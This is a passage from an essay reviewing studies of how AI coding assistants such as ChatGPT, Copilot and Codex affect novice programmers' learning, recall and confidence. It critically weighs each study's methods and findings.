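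The students were not simply fooled by the chatbot. After all three sessions, they ranked the tutor well above it for understanding an algorithm.

### Better code, weaker recall

Christian Bergh and colleagues compared larger groups of true novices in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). They recruited 59 first-year students at the University of New South Wales who were taking or had just finished their first programming course, and analysed the results of 55. Of these, 29 could use ChatGPT-4.5 and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. Both groups had 30 minutes to complete three short programs in C.

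The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the Google group 69%. Both groups then answered ten open questions about the programming concepts involved and the details of their own solutions, without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. On the same questions 48 hours later, they scored 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten very little, so the gap must have arisen during the session.

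For one question, students had to write down any line of the code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of the Google group could do this accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group and one student in the Google group could not recall even part of a line.

Bergh and colleagues also asked students what percentage of their submitted answers they considered their own. The average was 45% with ChatGPT and 81% with Google. The study did not measure self-efficacy, which may differ from this sense of ownership. A student might consider half the code ChatGPT's and still be sure that she could have written all of it.

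Recall is also an imperfect measure of programming skill, because a student may be able to rewrite code she has forgotten, or may remember a line she doesn't understand. A student who remembers nothing about a program she handed in ten minutes earlier probably didn't learn much from it, but only a new programming task could confirm that.

The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the tasks, an average of 16 minutes compared with 24, so they may have remembered less because they saw less of the material. Bergh and colleagues did not adjust for time because the time saved was itself an effect of ChatGPT. This makes sense for estimating the overall effect, but it doesn't show whether the ChatGPT group would have remembered as much as the other group if they had spent the time they saved studying the code.

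How students used ChatGPT may also matter. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT for checking or debugging. If the weak recall came mainly from the 15, that would suggest a problem with copying more than with having an assistant. But students chose their own approach, so even a clear difference between the groups could reflect how well prepared they were.

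### A retest after a week

In *Fast and Forgettable*, Gardella and colleagues tested whether students could program the same tasks again by themselves. The 22 students had worked on four short Python tasks with another student and on four others with Copilot. About a week later, they came back and attempted all eight alone. Scores out of 100 depended on the number of tasks completed and the time left over:

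score = tasks completed × (20 + 5 × share of the time left)

| | First done with another student | First done with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 74.3 | 88.4 |
| Alone, a week later | 71.7 | 66.9 |

Scores fell by 2.7 points for the tasks first done with a partner and by 21.5 for those first done with Copilot. Most of that difference comes from the first session, when students scored 14.1 points higher with Copilot than with a partner. The rest comes from the retest, when they scored 4.8 points lower on the tasks first done with Copilot. Only the retest difference could reflect a loss of learning, and it was not significant (*p* = .40). The interval runs from about 17 points lower after working with Copilot to 7 points higher, so the study does not rule out either a serious loss or a modest benefit.

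Gardella and colleagues found a slightly clearer loss among the 11 students who were the stronger partner in their pair. These students scored 3.4 points lower on tasks first done with Copilot, perhaps because they had learned by explaining the code to their weaker partners. The difference just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = .054). The weaker partners' average difference was 6.2 points, but their results varied so much that this could easily be noise.

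The conditions also favored learning more than those of a normal assignment. The researchers told students to balance productivity with understanding, announced a later "retention test", and asked them to study their solutions in any time left over. Students had more time for this when they used Copilot. With a deadline to meet, they would probably have stopped as soon as the program worked. The retest used the same tasks, so it measured whether students could reproduce a solution but not whether they could solve a new problem.

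The students graded their own performance similarly whether they had worked with a partner or with Copilot, and when they later worked alone, their scores were also similar. Gardella and colleagues point out that the self-grades therefore matched the retest scores better than the first session's scores. So Copilot did not visibly inflate students' view of their own ability, at least when they graded work they had just finished.

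### No loss among younger learners in 2023

An earlier and longer experiment gave a more encouraging result. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never written text-based code. During seven training sessions, 33 of them could use OpenAI's Codex, an early code-generating model, and 36 could not. The researchers then tested everyone without Codex or documentation, the next day and again a week later.

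| Average score | Codex group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs in training, with or without Codex | 80% | 44% |
| Writing programs unaided, the next day | 61% | 63% |
| Writing programs unaided, a week later | 59% | 50% |
| Changing given programs unaided, a week later | 48% | 35% |

None of the unaided differences in the table was significant, so there is no sign that Codex harmed learning. Among learners who had scored well on a test of Scratch (a programming language made of visual blocks) before the training, the Codex group did significantly better at writing programs a week later (86% compared with 63%). Among those who had scored poorly, the averages were 34% and 36%. The benefit for better-prepared learners comes from one of many comparisons between small groups, so the result needs to be replicated.

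The contrast with the later studies is more likely due to regular practice without Codex than to a weaker assistant. After each task, learners had another in which they had to change the program by hand, without Codex, and human instructors sent back wrong programs with feedback. This is much like the practice Bandura recommended, and students who paste one assignment after another into a chatbot don't get it. The assistant was already capable, since Codex could solve 41 of the 45 training tasks from the task description alone, and learners submitted its code unchanged in about half of the tasks for which they used it.

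Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked learners how they felt but did not use a self-efficacy scale. Both groups thought they had learned about Python. The Codex group was significantly more eager to continue programming, and was no less able to program unaided.

### The "illusion of competence"

Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) made the phrase prominent in research on novice programmers with *The Widening Gap*. They watched 21 CS1 students write a C++ program that reads in numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. Students had 35 minutes and could use both GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. The researchers tracked their eye movements, asked them to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards.

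All but one student finished the task. Some finished quickly by accepting only code they had already planned to write. Ten struggled, but nine of them still produced a working program with AI's help. In an earlier study with the same problem but without AI, 11 of 31 students ran out of time, and all 11 knew they had failed. Prather and colleagues argue that AI hid this kind of failure from similar students, who finished believing they understood more than they did.

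One student described using ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", then copied its code and had to ask the researcher how a loop stops. Another said ChatGPT had helped validate their own ideas, although it had supplied the solution. These are convincing examples of students misjudging how much help they had received.

The findings are less convincing as evidence that students overrated their own ability. The student who credited ChatGPT with validating ideas had also said "I am a failure" during the task. Another who struggled told the interviewer, "I really don't understand code at all." Students who had more difficulties tended to make more negative remarks about their own ability (*r* = .55). On a self-efficacy questionnaire a week later, students with better course grades tended to be more confident (*r* = .55). The whole class could still have been overconfident,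 but these correlations suggest that weaker students were generally less sure of their ability than stronger ones.

Prather and colleagues did not measure learning, so they had no unaided score to compare with students' beliefs. They inferred from watching the nine students work that all nine would have failed without AI. That seems likely for at least some of them, but a second problem without AI would have tested it directly.

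### A two-part exam

*Between Tool and Trouble* (Rojas-Galeano, Tejada and Marmolejo-Ramos, 2025) followed assisted work with an unaided task for 20 students in an introductory object-oriented Java course in Bogotá. In the first part of an exam, the students had 90 minutes to build a program for managing a cinema's listings and could use any AI assistant. A week later, on computers without internet access, they had 30 minutes to add a small feature to their own program, such as a button that updates certain films.

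In a survey at the next class, students said AI had helped them understand the code and made them more confident in the first part. They differed in how confident they felt without it, and many named Java syntax as a major obstacle. Rojas-Galeano and colleagues conclude that students had trouble applying what they knew without AI and underestimated both their reliance on it and their difficulties.

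The paper gives no exam scores to support this. It relies on students reporting moderate AI use when instructors had seen widespread use, and calling the second part moderately difficult when they had visibly struggled. But the survey asked whether the second part was *easier* than the first. A student who answered "moderately" was comparing a small extension with a whole program, and may well have been right even if she found both hard. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody could compare a student's answers with her exam. The two-part format is a good way to test whether confidence is justified if researchers link survey answers to exam scores.

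Self-ratings alone are not enough to judge ability. In *Fluency Without Evidence*, Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 20 postgraduates in two research methods courses who used a chatbot that was supposed to ask questions instead of giving answers. These students were not novice programmers, though one course involved data analysis in R. Over the semester, students' ratings of their own understanding of AI rose, but their scores on a few knowledge questions did not change. The researchers warn that the higher ratings may reflect more confidence, not more ability.

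Zahra and colleagues found no change in critical thinking or metacognitive awareness, both of which students rated themselves. This contradicts their claim that everything that changed was self-reported and everything that did not was measured by performance. Only three knowledge questions, used in one of the courses, tested performance. With so few questions and students, the study could easily have missed a real gain in knowledge.

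### How confidence and skill could come apart

Students who credit themselves with code that the assistant wrote may gain confidence without gaining skill. The evidence suggests that many students don't do this. Gardella's participants got better results with Copilot but did not grade themselves higher, and Bergh and colleagues found that students with ChatGPT claimed only 45% of the code. That figure looks surprisingly accurate, because if the 15 students who accepted ChatGPT's solutions had claimed nothing and the 14 who wrote their own code had claimed everything, the average would have been 14/29, or 48%.

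The students' answers were accurate on average but varied widely. Some who had pasted in everything may have claimed most of the code, while others who had written their own claimed too little. None of these studies tested whether the students who claimed the most credit were also the most overconfident. An experiment could test this by showing half of the students exactly how much of their program the assistant had written, then asking all of them how confident they were about writing the next one alone.

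Students with an assistant also run into fewer errors. In training, Kazemitabaar and colleagues recorded an average of 1.28 errors per task in the Codex group and 2.17 in the group without Codex, mostly because Codex saved learners from syntax errors. Repeated failure lowers self-efficacy, so fewer errors could make students more confident, but they could also give students less practice in fixing errors. A week after the training, the Codex group made significantly more errors when writing programs alone (1.58 compared with 0.99 per task). However, the Codex group skipped only 14% of the tasks, compared with 33% for the other group, so it had more chances to make errors.

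These studies link using an assistant to meeting fewer errors, but they do not test whether meeting fewer errors makes students more confident. Researchers could test this by holding the amount of help constant and varying the errors, for example by having the editor silently correct missing brackets for half of a class.

Finally, students may mistake ease for understanding. Assistants make the work feel easier. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gardella's participants rated the mental demand at about 43 with a human partner and 20 with Copilot. In Bergh's experiment, both groups reported similar effort on the first task, but effort then rose much more in the Google group. A student who easily reads a finished solution might conclude that she could have written it, although recognising a correct program is easier than writing one.

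Some students noticed the difference. One of Gardella's participants said Copilot "limited me in my ability to think", and several others felt less engaged when using it. Neither experiment measured how well students expected to do on the later test, so neither can show whether the ease of working with an assistant misled the rest. Yong and colleagues asked about confidence only after the quiz, when students who had overestimated their understanding might already have realized it.

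Researchers could ask students to predict their scores just before the unaided test, which would add one question. If both of Bergh's groups had predicted 60% on the first recall test, the Google group would have overestimated its score by 7 percentage points and the ChatGPT group by 19, despite equal confidence. If the students who found the tasks easiest also overestimated their scores the most, that would be much better evidence that ease had misled them.
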